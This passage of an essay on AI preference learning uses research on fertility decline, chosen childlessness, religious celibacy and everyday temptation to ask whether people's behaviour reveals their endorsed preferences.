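
### Why families became smaller

Colleran reviews several rival evolutionary explanations. One is *adaptive lag*, the same mismatch between evolved drives and modern conditions that makes a taste for sugar harmful. People evolved to strive for sex and status, not for any particular family size, and two centuries is too short for selection to adjust them to abundance and effective contraceptives. If adaptive lag is the full explanation, a couple using contraception aren't overriding any evolved drive.

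The dates fit this explanation poorly if it refers to modern contraceptives. Alvergne and Stevens (2021) point out in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics* that Europe's birth rates began to fall about two centuries before the pill went on sale. Albania's fell steeply between 1960 and 1990, but contraception was not legal there until 1992. Colleran notes that withdrawal was critical to many fertility declines. A man who withdraws resists an impulse when he feels it most strongly, and so does a couple who abstain for part of every month. These couples come closer to overriding a drive than a woman on the pill does, though we would still need to know whether both partners approved of the effort.

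A second explanation is that parents have fewer children so that they can equip each one better. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) attribute small families partly to the growing importance of education in determining wages. On this account, people evolved to pursue wealth and status for themselves and their children because those things used to lead to more surviving descendants. Schooling now raises wages so much that parents can always find something more to spend on a child. But nearly all children survive without the extra spending, and few adults are too poor to reproduce, so the spending makes children more successful without producing more grandchildren.

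Suppose a couple want a third child but stop at two so that they can pay for both children to go to university. This may be an endorsed preference, since they can explain their choice and would give the same reasons again. But, as with the dieter who wants to be admired, other drives may simply have been stronger. Love for their two children, together with a wish for status, may have outweighed the desire for a third. This competition between drives explains why the couple feel torn, but not whether reflection affected their decision.

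The third explanation concerns inheritance. In some herding and farming societies, a son needs livestock or land before he can marry. A father with a hundred cattle can provide for two sons, but if he has eight, several may never marry. Parents could therefore have more grandchildren by having fewer children. Colleran classes this kind of low fertility as maladaptive today, although the strategy may have been adaptive in the past. According to some related theories, small families are still adaptive because they protect a lineage from losing social status and dying out. If those theories were right, parents of two would not be acting against their fitness.

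The last explanation is that people learn from one another to want small families. Colleran remarks that only one person can become the chief executive of a company, whereas most people can become parents. People who compete successfully for such positions have often put off having children to do so, and their success makes them visible. Other people copy them, and may copy their small families along with their ambition. Teachers are especially well placed to spread this preference, since each influences hundreds of pupils and has usually spent years in education.

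Mathematical models show how this could work even though a preference for few children reduces the number of people who can inherit it. In one that Colleran describes, a wish for fewer children spreads against strong natural selection if people learn a good deal from their peers and don't conform too strongly to a norm of large families. In the model, education speeds this up by increasing how much people learn from each other. In another, the cause is that people who move to cities see less of their families and so hear less encouragement to have a baby, since relatives are slightly more likely than friends to give it.

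The evidence for all this is mixed. Alvergne and Stevens report that there is still no direct causal evidence that people adopt small families by copying prestigious people, and little evidence that relatives discourage contraception. In rural Poland, women were more likely to use contraception if their female relatives did. Other studies there found that communities and social networks predicted fertility and contraceptive use better than individual characteristics did.

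Cultural transmission makes premise 2 harder to establish. One woman might have two children because everyone she admires has two, without ever considering another number. Another might have learned from a teacher that women could choose, thought about it for ten years, and chosen two. Both got an idea from someone else, but only the second thought it over, and the models do not represent that difference.

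These explanations are compatible. Colleran suggests that different causes may explain why low fertility begins, spreads and persists. A single couple could be using contraceptives their ancestors never had, saving for university fees, worrying about how to divide a farm, and copying their neighbours.

### Whether small families leave more descendants

Some theories hold that having few children is still a good long-term reproductive strategy. Researchers can test them by checking whether people with fewer children eventually have as many grandchildren or great-grandchildren as people with larger families.

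In *Does Observed Fertility Behavior Maximize Fitness among New Mexican Men?* (1995), Kaplan and his colleagues tested this with data on 7,107 men living in Albuquerque. Men from smaller families had more education and higher incomes but did not have more children of their own. A father who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would therefore have done best to have far more children than most of these men had.

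The sample included only men from one American city and followed only one generation of their offspring, which left room for doubt, since the advantage might take longer to appear. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) used much better data. It followed 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and traced their descendants up to 2009 through national registers.

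The parents of these people had 3.2 children on average. Those who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than those from families of seven or more. They were also much more likely to enter university, and they earned more. The benefits were largest for families already well off. Most of these benefits were still detectable, though smaller, among the original parents' great-grandchildren.

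None of this success led to extra descendants. To measure long-term fitness, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied that number by how closely the descendant was related to the person born in Uppsala. They then added up the results for all of that person's descendants. For example, a granddaughter shares a quarter of her grandmother's genes by descent, so if she could expect two more children, she would add 0.5 to her grandmother's total.

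This total rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, across the whole range. If moderate-sized families were best, it would have peaked and then fallen. The number of children a person had correlated strongly with the estimate of long-term fitness (0.84), and the number of grandchildren even more strongly (0.97). The people in the sample averaged 1.7 children, far below the number that would have left the most descendants.

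The study covers one region of Sweden, which has an unusually generous welfare state, and its fitness estimates assume that the country's birth and death rates would stay at their 2009 levels. It also counts only direct descendants, so it leaves out the contribution of a childless woman who helps her sister raise four children instead of three. Still, Colleran found no evidence from any modern population that low-fertility families eventually recover the lost fitness. On present evidence, people who limit their families usually reduce their fitness.

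People who limit the size of their families may not know that they are reducing their fitness. A couple in Uppsala who stopped at two children in 1925 could reasonably have believed that this gave their line its best chance of surviving. Someone who decides to have no children could hardly believe that, so chosen childlessness is the clearest evidence for the part of premise 1 that concerns fitness.

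### Low fertility as an evolved response

Many evolutionary demographers have argued that the decline in family size may be adaptive rather than a departure from what people evolved to do, as Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder explain in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* (2016). Children in modern economies no longer produce much for the household, relatives live too far away to help, and parents can be more confident that a child they invest in will survive. Parents who respond by having fewer children could be using an evolved ability to adjust family size to conditions. Foragers who have to carry their infants also tend to have fewer children than farmers, who can put their children to work.

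Some evidence for this view comes from Finland. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa, 2012) uses church records and genealogies to study 1,947 mothers whose first births fell between 1880 and 1979. Mothers who had their first child in the 1880s had 5.3 children on average, and 73 per cent of those children lived to fifteen. Mothers who had their first child in the 1950s had 2.4 on average, and 99 per cent lived to fifteen. Both groups had about two children who went on to have children themselves.

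Liu and colleagues suggest that mothers were avoiding the risk of raising no child to adulthood. In the 1880s, a woman needed about four children to keep that risk below 5 per cent. By the 1900s she needed three, and from the 1950s the risk was close to zero even with one. Actual family sizes fell some decades after the required number did, as one might expect if women had to see other children survive before trusting that their own would. Women mostly had fewer children by stopping earlier, and only began starting later in about 1970, when waiting had become safe.

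This plausibly explains why women stopped at two or three children when their grandmothers had not, but it does not show that two or three maximised fitness. In every decade, mothers who had more children, at least up to nine, generally ended up with more children who reproduced. The study also includes only mothers, and someone who chooses to have no children accepts the outcome these women were supposedly avoiding.

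Even if the dissenters were right about small families, it would make little difference to what the parents value. If the Swedish data had shown that couples with two children had the most great-grandchildren, a woman who had two because she wanted time to paint would have maximised her fitness by accident. An AI would be wrong to infer from this that she cared about fitness.

### Chosen and constrained childlessness

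Childlessness is older than modern contraception. In the Finnish records, a quarter of the daughters who lived to 45 never had children, but nobody recorded how many of them had wanted to.

Surveys can be used to distinguish chosen childlessness from other kinds. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal, psychologists at Michigan State University, use *childfree* only for people who have no children and do not want any. They have separate categories for people who plan to have children, people who wanted children but could not have them, and people who are undecided. In *Prevalence, Age of Decision, and Interpersonal Warmth Judgements of Childfree Adults* (2022), they found that about 22 per cent of adults in a Michigan sample were childfree. Using a national survey, they later found that the childfree share of American non-parents of reproductive age had risen from 14 per cent in 2002 to 29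 per cent in 2022.

The Pew Research Center (2024), in *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don't Have Children*, reported a similar rise. In 2023, 47 per cent of childless Americans under 50 thought they were unlikely ever to have children, up from 37 per cent in 2018. Of this group, 57 per cent said a major reason was that they just didn't want to. Other major reasons were wanting to focus on other things (44 per cent), worry about the state of the world (38 per cent) and feeling unable to afford a child (36 per cent).

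The most common answer, that people just don't want children, is the least helpful to the argument for endorsed preferences. A man who gives it may never have felt a desire for children, and he may not have reflected much on its absence. His childlessness counts against fitness as a value target, but he has reported no conflict between a drive and his judgement.

A woman who has always wanted a daughter, but decides not to have children because she fears what the world will be like in fifty years, is better evidence for premise 2. She has a desire, a reason for not acting on it, and a view about which should prevail. The person who can't afford a child has a reason too, but a large enough pay rise would remove it. Some people neither chose childlessness nor had it forced on them. Among childless people aged 50 and over in Pew's survey, 39 per cent said a major reason was that it just never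 happened, more than the 31 per cent who said they hadn't wanted children.

The United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) examined such constraints in *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), using a survey of more than 14,000 people in fourteen countries. About one in five expected not to have the number of children they wanted. Money was the most common obstacle, and 39 per cent said financial limits had affected or would affect their family size. Age also limits family size. Aitken explains that women's fertility drops rapidly after about age 36 and that IVF can't reverse this, which many people do not realise. Some women who postpone having children therefore have fewer than they wanted, after treatments that had little chance of working.

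Governments have also lowered birth rates directly. Aitken mentions India and China among the places where officials used family-planning services to meet population targets, sometimes by coercion. A woman with one child in such a place might have wanted exactly one, but her family size is no evidence that she did.

### Reading preferences from births

A learning system that treated births as revealed preferences would make two opposite mistakes. Take a woman of 44 who wanted two children, spent her thirties looking for a partner and saving for a flat, and has none. The system would infer that she prefers a life without children. If it had been advising her during those years, it would have suggested smaller flats and jobs with more travel, and would have treated each step she took on its advice as further evidence of that preference. Her cousin also wanted two children but has four, two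 of them from pregnancies she had tried to avoid. The system would infer that she prefers a large family, and might start advising her on that basis.

The mistakes can also cancel out when averaged. The two cousins each wanted two children and have an average of two. Comparing the average number of births with the average number wanted would show a perfect match, even though the system would be wrong about both women.

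The second mistake is common. In the UNFPA survey, about one adult in three had experienced an unintended pregnancy, their own or a partner's. One cause, which Alvergne and Stevens describe, is that about one in five women worldwide who have used a modern contraceptive stop while they still want to delay or prevent a pregnancy. The most common reasons are side effects and worries about their health. Others include cost, a partner who wants a child, and rumours that hormonal methods cause cancer or infertility.

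These reasons call for different responses. Suppose three women stop having their contraceptive injection in the same month. One wants a baby. Another dislikes the irregular bleeding and has decided, after thinking it over, that she would rather risk pregnancy. The third hopes to have a child in five years and has heard that the injection will make her permanently infertile. The clinic's records would show a missed appointment for each. The first woman needs nothing from the clinic unless she asks, the second might welcome another method, and the third needs accurate information about the injection before anyone can tell what she prefers.

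Starting contraception is ambiguous too. In sub-Saharan Africa, women who use it often have *more* children than women who don't, and Colleran criticises models of cultural evolution for assuming that women who use it want small families. Alvergne and Stevens describe women in rural Gambia who use contraception to recover between births so that they will be in better health for the next one. If a system saw one of these women at the clinic and concluded that she wanted to stop having children, it would be wrong, because contraception is part of her plan for a large family.

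Asking people how many children they want would avoid many of these errors, but it would not be enough. A woman who would have wanted three may say one because she has got used to the idea that she can't afford more. Philosophers call this an *adaptive preference*, one that a person forms by adjusting her wants to limited or unjust options. Her answer is sincere, but a system that relied on it alone would miss that she had adjusted her wants to what she could afford.

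### Regret as a check on endorsement

If someone endorses a decision, we might expect her to still endorse it later. Sterilisation is a useful test because it is meant to be permanent. In *Poststerilization Regret* (1999), Hillis and colleagues followed 11,232 American women for up to fourteen years after sterilisation. The estimated chance of expressing regret within that time was about 20 per cent for women sterilised at 30 or younger and about 6 per cent for those sterilised after 30.

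Age matters, and a system advising a woman of 24 should be less sure than she is about what she will want at 38. It might reasonably mention a reversible long-acting method. But about four in five of the younger women did not express regret, so a doctor who refused them all would have turned away many more women who knew what they wanted than women who were mistaken. Most of the women in the study were already mothers, and those with regrets usually wanted another child, so the figures may not apply to someone who has never wanted children.

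Regret does not always show that a person didn't endorse her earlier preference. A woman may be sterilized after deciding with her husband that their family is complete, then lose him, remarry, and wish she could have a child with her second husband. Nothing was wrong with her first decision. Another woman might regret the operation because nobody made it clear to her that it was permanent. Her case is different because she would not have approved at the time if she had known that.

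Parents can regret having children, which people who warn the childfree about regret often forget. Piotrowski (2021), in *How Many Parents Regret Having Children and How It Is Linked to Their Personality and Health*, surveyed two samples of Polish parents and found that about 11 to 14 per cent would not have children if they could choose again. The true share could be higher, because regret is hard to admit, even anonymously, for parents who may love their children very much. If possible regret were a reason to disregard a wish for sterilisation, it would also be some reason to disregard a wish for a baby, and few people would want an AI to do that.

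The evidence about later life is thinner. In *Regret and Psychological Well-Being among Voluntarily and Involuntarily Childless Women and Mothers* (2002), Jeffries and Konnert studied 72 women in middle and old age. Those who were childless by choice were less likely to have regrets about children than those who had wanted them. The sample is too small to show how common regret is among older childfree people, and some of them may have come to terms with an earlier disappointment that they no longer report. Still, the difference is what we would expect if choosing childlessness and being unable to have children are different experiences with the same reproductive outcome.

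### Selection for a stronger wish for children

Before reliable contraception, people who wanted sex would probably have children whether or not they wanted them. Now the number they have depends much more on whether they want children. If the desire for children is partly inherited, through genes or upbringing, people who feel it strongly will make up a growing share of later generations.

A simple example shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 10 per cent of women long for children and have three each, while the other 90 per cent have one and a half on average. Half of all children are girls, all of them survive, and every daughter belongs to the same group as her mother. The ratio of the first group to the second doubles in each generation, so after five generations the women who long for children make up 78 per cent of all women. The population shrinks for three generations and then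 starts to grow again.

Real daughters do not take after their mothers so reliably. Colleran describes two models by Kolk and colleagues. In one, children faithfully inherit their parents' preferences, and high fertility always takes over in the end. In the other, people can also pick up preferences elsewhere, and small families can persist, but only if new ways of life that go with having few children keep appearing quickly enough. The Swedish study is consistent with selection for larger families, because people with more children left more descendants. However, Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data and could not tell whether the relevant traits were becoming more common.

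Aitken expects selection to favour high fertility less than it used to, but he is mainly concerned with the biological ability to conceive. When most couples want only two children, conceiving easily gives little advantage, and fertility treatment allows some couples who have difficulty conceiving to have children too. Selection for the ability to have children could therefore weaken while selection for the desire to have them strengthens.

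If the forecast is right, people a few centuries from now may feel about childlessness as Pinker imagined people would feel about the pill if it had grown on trees in the ancient savanna. More of them would long for babies, and those who decided against having any would more often be overriding a drive. Selection would bring this about by changing who is born, not by changing the minds of people now alive. If a woman has thought about it and wants no children, she has no reason to reconsider just because other people's great-grandchildren may find her choice hard to understand. An AI that nudged her towards motherhood because of the forecast would be serving evolutionary fitness rather than her. An AI still in use three hundred years from now would have to learn what people want from the people it serves then.

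## Religious celibacy

A monk who keeps his vow of celibacy seems to act against his reproductive fitness and, if he feels sexual desire, to override a drive too. If monks and nuns keep their vows because they have thought about how to live and approve of the sacrifice, their celibacy is some of the best possible evidence for the argument for endorsed preferences.

In one county of Gansu Province in western China, where Amdo Tibetans farm and herd yaks and sheep, about 15 per cent of the male population are celibate Buddhist monks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, report that families typically send these boys to a monastery between the ages of seven and ten. Boys that young can hardly have weighed celibacy against marriage, so their parents probably made the decision. Some anthropologists think that sending a son to a monastery gave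 the parents more grandchildren.

### How a celibate son could help his parents' genes

Some researchers see religious celibacy as another mismatch between evolved minds and modern societies. Others suggest that vows requiring sacrifice convinced onlookers that religious leaders were sincere, which helped their religions spread. The biologist Robert Trivers speculated in 1974 that celibacy might benefit the celibate's family. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues turned his suggestion into a mathematical model in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits* (2022).

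The reasoning starts from the same inheritance problem that may have led some herders and farmers to have fewer children, which is that sons need property to marry. Because a monk does not inherit, his brothers inherit more, so they find wives more easily and have more children. If they have more extra children than the monk would have had himself, his parents end up with more grandchildren.

Natural selection can favour celibacy only if the monk's brothers benefit more than his neighbours do. In a simpler version of the model, the monk drops out of the competition for wives and does nothing else for his family. Selection never favours celibacy in that version, because any man in the village can benefit from the reduced competition, whether or not he is related to the monk.

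Suppose a couple have two sons and thirty yaks. If the sons divide the herd, the elder can expect two children and the younger can expect one. If the younger becomes a monk, the elder keeps the whole herd and can expect 3.5 children. The parents can then expect 3.5 grandchildren instead of three, so sending the younger son away raises their fitness.

Celibacy has lowered the man's own inclusive fitness. He would share half his genes with a child of his own, but he shares only a quarter with a nephew or niece. He has given up one child, worth 0.5, for 1.5 extra nephews and nieces, worth 0.375. His celibacy would raise his fitness only if it led his brother to have more than two extra children. It would raise his parents' fitness if his brother had more than one, because they are equally related to all their grandchildren.

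The general version lets *c* stand for the reproductive cost to the monk and *b* for the benefit to his brothers. Selection favours parents who send a son to the monastery when *b* > *c*. It favours a boy who chooses to go, assuming that he and his brothers have the same parents, when

−*c*(1 − *k*) + *b*(½ − *k*) > 0

Here *k* = (1 − *d*)²*r*, where *d* is the chance that a man leaves his home village before marrying and *r* is the boy's relatedness to the other boys born there. If every man leaves, *k* is zero and the condition becomes *b* > 2*c*, as in the example. If men stay, some of the brother's extra children take the place of cousins, so the benefit has to be larger, for example 2.25 times the cost when *k* is 0.1. The parents' threshold does not depend on where their sons live.

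The benefit also shrinks as more families send sons away, because having a monk for a brother gives a man little advantage if most of his rivals have one too. The model therefore predicts that only a minority of men will be monks, and that there will be more of them where parents decide who becomes one. Micheletti and colleagues treat the tendency as if it were genetic to calculate who gains, but they think people most likely acquire the practice from their culture.

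### The dispute over the Tibetan families

To find out whether monks' families benefit, the researchers collected data in 2017 from 530 households in 21 villages in Gansu. The households included 268 living monks and only five nuns. In a sample of 934 men, those with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as those whose brothers were all laymen (95 per cent confidence interval 1.39 to 2.20). Men with a monk brother had about as many children as men with no brothers, which suggests that monks helped their brothers by not competing with them rather than through prestige.

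Other results fit the same explanation. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations*, found that boys with an older brother were more likely to become monks, and that men with a monk brother were wealthier. Micheletti and colleagues found no clear benefit for monks' sisters, who do not usually compete with them for the herd, though this comparison included only 174 women. In a sample of 2,269, men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers (interval 1.04 to 1.27).

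von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that a brother's gain of 1.75 times isn't enough. If two lay sons would each have the average number of children, a monk and his brother together have 1.75 times the average, which is less than two. Parents of three sons could still come out ahead, but a government policy had limited families in the area to three children since the late 1980s, so few would have three sons.

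They also criticised the comparison of fathers with and without a monk son. The men without one included fathers who had only daughters and fathers with one son, who were unlikely to send him to a monastery because firstborn sons rarely become monks. If these fathers had fewer grandchildren for some other reason, monks' fathers would look successful by contrast. The critics could not test this because the public data left out the number of sons. Micheletti and colleagues later explained that releasing all the variables requested would have made 43 per cent of the grandfathers identifiable.

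In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) compared firstborn men who had exactly one younger brother. Those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was not (n = 134, interval 1.12 to 2.27). The researchers added that the gain need not be twofold, because younger brothers have fewer children even when they are not monks. Among non-monks with a brother, firstborns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45.

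These figures can replace the invented ones in the yak example. A firstborn has about 1.72 children if his brother is a monk and 1.08 if not, a gain of 0.64. The monk gives up 0.45 children, so his parents gain about 0.19 of a grandchild. But his own inclusive fitness falls, because 0.64 nephews and nieces are worth 0.16 to him, while 0.45 children would have been worth 0.225.

However, the average for younger brothers is probably too low. The sample included men born as late as 2000, who were about seventeen when surveyed, and younger brothers are more likely than firstborns to be too young to have had all their children. If younger brothers eventually have as many children as firstborns, the critics are right that a gain of 1.59 times leaves the parents of two sons worse off.

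The reply also repeated the comparison of fathers using only men with at least two sons, as the critics had asked. This left 236 men, about a tenth of the original sample. Monks' fathers had 1.14 times as many grandchildren, but the interval ran from 0.86 to 1.51, so the data fit a modest loss as well as a large gain. Micheletti and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that monks' fathers showed no apparent loss of grandchildren. They also pointed out that their model would predict no difference between fathers if families were already sending the best number of sons to monasteries. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the theory, since either a difference or no difference would fit it.

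There is fairly good evidence that men do better when a brother becomes a monk, but much weaker evidence that their parents end up with more grandchildren. Older family members might also live longer. Among 713 Tibetans aged 50 and over, Zhou, Chen and colleagues found that those with a monk in the household had a 69 per cent lower risk of dying over about seven years. But only 54 people died, and households that send a son to a monastery may differ from their neighbours in ways the researchers did not measure.

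### Celibacy in other societies

If parents use celibacy to reduce competition among their children, it should be more common where that competition is strongest. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) tested this using ethnographic records of 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. They expected more monks where the groom's family pays for a marriage and more nuns where the bride's family pays.

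The table converts their estimates into odds ratios. A value of 2 means the condition doubled the odds of finding celibacy, and 1 means it made no difference. The last column gives the probability, according to their statistical models, that the association runs in the direction they predicted.

| Condition | Odds multiplied by (90% interval) | Probability of predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| **Any celibacy (333 societies)** | | |
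| Polyandry instead of polygyny, with monogamy in between | 3.4 (1.8 to 6.3) | Over 99% |
| Inherited land | 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9) | 89% |
| Large payments at marriage | 1.2 (0.7 to 2.1) | 67% |
| **Monks (44 societies with celibacy)** | | |
| Payments from the groom's family | 1.9 (0.9 to 3.8) | 93% |
| Inheritance by sons | 1.8 (0.8 to 3.9) | 90% |
| Polygyny | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.6) | 76% |
| **Nuns (44 societies with celibacy)** | | |
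| Monogamy or polyandry | 1.6 (0.8 to 3.3) | 88% |
| Payments from the bride's family | 1.3 (0.7 to 2.7) | 76% |

All eight associations are in the predicted direction, but seven of their intervals include 1. The exception is marriage type, and most of that difference is between polygyny, where a man has several wives, and monogamy. Polyandry, where a woman has several husbands, contributes less.

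Even this association could have another cause. Christianity requires monogamy and also honours celibacy, so the two could occur together without rivalry between siblings. When Šaffa and colleagues let the association differ between religions, it was weak and uncertain in all of them. They also had no direct measure of sibling rivalry, and they counted celibacy as absent wherever the records did not mention it.

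Their historical examples fit the theory better. In the Chungcheong province of Korea, where daughters received large dowries, nunneries outnumbered monasteries three to one. Elite families in late medieval and early modern Europe put many daughters in convents as dowries rose. But dowries also burdened high-caste Hindu families, and Hindu societies had no comparable tradition of nuns. Šaffa and colleagues suggest this may be because dowries there rose only recently, or because some families killed infant daughters instead.

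### Whose preference a vow expresses

Even if celibacy did raise parents' fitness, monks would still be overriding a drive. A monk may have nephews who would not have been born without his share of the herd, and he can still want sex. His own inclusive fitness may well be lower too, as it was in both calculations. The Tibetan research therefore does little to weaken premise 1, that people knowingly act against their drives or their fitness. It is a bigger problem for premise 2, that an endorsed preference prevailed, because the monk's parents may have made the choice.

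In *Crusaders, monks and family fortunes*, Tureček, Fořt and Flegr (2025) describe an old hypothesis that male homosexuality is a *xenoadaptation*, a trait controlled by another individual's genes and serving that individual's interests. Without the genetics, the idea also fits a boy whose parents make him a monk. He is the one who lives celibately, but his parents chose it and may benefit at his expense.

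The parents need not be thinking about grandchildren when they send a son to the monastery. Micheletti and colleagues list other reasons that Tibetan parents give. A lama may have told them that a sick boy should become a monk if he recovers. They may want religious merit, be too poor to support another child, or want to avoid dividing the herd. Some say that the boy had shown an interest in monks. If the parents thought hard about their reasons, sending him expresses *their* endorsed preference. Only the last reason concerns what the boy wanted, and an interest in monks at eight is very different from a considered decision to give up marriage.

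A learning system that inferred that the 268 monks in the survey preferred celibacy would attribute their parents' decisions to them. It would make a similar mistake about the *aclla* of the Inca empire, secluded women whom Šaffa and colleagues also discuss. The authorities required them to be celibate and could execute them for breaking the rule, so their celibacy showed what the authorities wanted and that the women wanted to avoid execution.

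An adult monk's decision to stay is stronger evidence of his own view if he could easily leave. Zhou, Chen and colleagues report that leaving has become more frequent among these Tibetans but is still very uncommon, since former monks face public disapproval and social exclusion. A monk who left would also have no inheritance to go back to. In Thailand, monasticism declined in the 1960s, after the government made schooling compulsory and new economic opportunities made sons less dependent on their parents. Some of the earlier monks might have preferred another life if one had been open to them. But the decline could also have come from parents, who had less reason to send their sons to monasteries once they could earn a living elsewhere.

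None of this shows that a particular monk would rather be doing something else. Two monks might each have an elder brother who inherited the whole herd and has five children. One monk spent a year working in the city, was offered a permanent job, and came back because he missed the prayers and the study. The other would leave tomorrow if he thought his mother could bear the shame. Celibacy has benefited their families equally, so an anthropologist who counted only the brothers' children could not tell which monk wants to stay. The first monk endorses the life his parents chose for him, whether or not it gave them more grandchildren.

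### Adults who choose celibacy

People who take vows as adults are better evidence for premise 2, particularly if their families would have preferred them not to. Catholic Online reports a survey of Catholics who had made perpetual vows in religious orders. About half said that somebody had discouraged them, including parents, other relatives and friends. About 4 per cent had educational debts, averaging roughly $29,100, and delayed entering by an average of four years to pay them off, which gave them plenty of time to change their minds.

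About half also said that a parish priest had encouraged them, and over 40 per cent said that friends had. Their vows are still their own, since people usually talk to others before a big decision. But if a young man has heard only from a priest who wants recruits, we should be less confident that he would still approve of his vow if he knew more.

Family circumstances can also matter when the entrant is an adult. Micheletti and colleagues cite research on nineteenth-century Ireland, where families that sent a son to the seminary were larger, richer and more likely to own land than other families. A younger son with no prospect of inheriting the farm might sincerely want to be a priest and also have few other ways to earn a respectable living. It would help to know whether he would still have gone if his father had offered him the farm.

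Some priests say they value celibacy for what it makes possible. *Occupational Stress and Catholic Priests*, a literature review, describes a qualitative study of 15 diocesan priests in the United States. They associated their promise of obedience with stability and with positive feelings about a commitment they had made freely. Celibacy also brought them positive feelings, and because they were not committed to one person, they could have a wide range of relationships and concentrate on their vocation. A person could examine these reasons and stand by them, as premise 2 requires. But the sample is very small, and because it includes only serving priests, it leaves out anyone who found celibacy unbearable and left.

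A priest may continue to serve even if he no longer approves of his promise of celibacy. The same review covers research in which priests who reported more spiritual dryness tended to be less satisfied with their lives and less engaged. A priest in this state might remain celibate because he expects the dryness to pass, or because he is fifty-five and has no other trade.

A priest's decision to leave is just as ambiguous. One priest may resign to get married because he has come to think that celibacy was a mistake for him. Another may resign because he has fallen in love, though he still thinks celibacy is the better life. A year earlier, the first might have wanted help planning a new career, and the second help keeping his vow.

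## Resisting appetites

The research on monks and priests does not record how often they feel sexual desire or what they do about it. Everyday appetites are easier to study. People get hungry, thirsty and tired several times a day, and they can report each time whether they gave in. Someone who turns down food while hungry is knowingly acting against an evolved drive, so premise 1 holds more clearly here than for contraception or celibacy. Premise 2 is still in doubt, because she may have turned the food down for a reason she would not endorse.

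### How often people resist

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a handheld device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, participants said whether they wanted something or had done so in the past half hour. If so, they rated how strong the desire was and how much it conflicted with their personal goals. They also said whether they had tried to resist it and whether they had acted on it, at least in part.

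Participants reported 7,827 desires. About half were desires to eat, sleep, drink or have sex, which are plausibly evolved drives, and many of the others were for things like media and tobacco. Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) used the same data in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist in Everyday Life* and found that desires for sleep and sex were the most intense. Desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, although both are addictive.

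Slightly more than half of the desires did not conflict with any goal. This fits the earlier point that a system serving people's endorsed preferences would also serve their drives much of the time.

Participants tried to resist 42 per cent of their desires. They acted on about 17 per cent of the desires they resisted and 70 per cent of those they did not. So out of every hundred desires, they acted on about 40 without resisting and another seven despite resisting. If an observer treated every satisfied desire as a revealed preference, about one in seven of those preferences would be a desire the person had tried to resist.

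The observer would also misread the desires people did not act on. People had not tried to resist about a third of these, and Hofmann and colleagues presume that something external got in the way, such as a lack of opportunity. A dieter might buy nothing, for example, only because the bakery was shut.

Stronger desires did not conflict with people's goals any more often than weaker ones, and people were about equally likely to try to resist them. But they gave in to about 26 per cent of the strongest desires they tried to resist, compared with 11 per cent of the weakest. A woman who resists a mild desire for cake on Monday and gives in to a strong one on Tuesday may have had the same view of eating cake on both days.

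Drinking made a larger difference. When people were very drunk, they acted on 55 per cent of the desires they tried to resist and 66 per cent of those they did not, so trying to resist hardly helped. They also reported more conflict between their desires and their goals than sober people did. Such occasions were rare in the study, but they suggest that a person's judgement can stay much the same while their behaviour changes greatly.

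Some of the successful resistance may have been due more to the presence of other people than to reflection. People gave in to 18 per cent of the desires they tried to resist when others were present, compared with 26 per cent when they were alone. Someone who worried only about what her colleagues would think would still have reported that she resisted.

Resistance can also come from standards that a person would be better off without. Participants who scored high on perfectionism felt more conflict about their desires and resisted more of them. Some may have held themselves to standards they would defend on reflection, but others may have felt guilty about an ordinary nap. Anorexia is a much more serious case, in which successful resistance can harm the person.

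The participants had an average age of 25 and most were students, so the percentages may not apply to older people. More importantly for premise 2, nobody asked them whether they endorsed the goals that conflicted with their desires. The study is good evidence that people often override evolved drives, but it cannot show how often they did so because of a preference they endorsed.

### Avoiding temptation

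People who scored high on a standard self-control questionnaire reported weaker desires and less conflict, and they tried to resist fewer of their desires. When they did resist, they were no more successful than people who scored lower. Independent raters also judged the kinds of desires they had to be less of a problem. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that such people may arrange their lives so that they seldom have to struggle.

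In *What's So Great About Self-Control?*, Milyavskaya and Inzlicht (2017) tested whether resisting desires helps people reach their goals. They asked 159 first-year students at McGill University to name four goals for the semester, such as learning French or getting a certain grade average. A few weeks later, the students received five text messages a day for a week, asking what they currently wanted, how much it conflicted with each goal and how hard they were trying to resist it. At the end of the semester, 107 of them rated their progress.

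Students who experienced more temptation made less progress, but how hard they resisted made no detectable difference to their progress. A statistical model in which resistance had no effect on a student's overall progress fitted the data about 24 times better than one that allowed for an effect. Students who experienced more temptation also felt more mentally exhausted, even after accounting for how hard they had tried to resist.

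However, the effect of temptation was uncertain, with a standardised size of −0.50 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.98 to −0.02, which only just excludes zero. It also appeared only in comparisons between students. If temptation itself held people back, we might expect a student whose temptations mostly interfered with her French to make less progress in French than in her other goals, but Milyavskaya and Inzlicht did not find this. They acknowledged that some other difference between the students could explain the result.

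Later work supports at least the finding that people with high self-control have fewer conflicts between their desires and their goals. Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, found this again in reports collected from 559 people on 32,049 occasions. They also found that people with high self-control were selective about when they indulged. A dieter who eats cake at her daughter's wedding, for example, may be following a decision she made weeks earlier, not lapsing.

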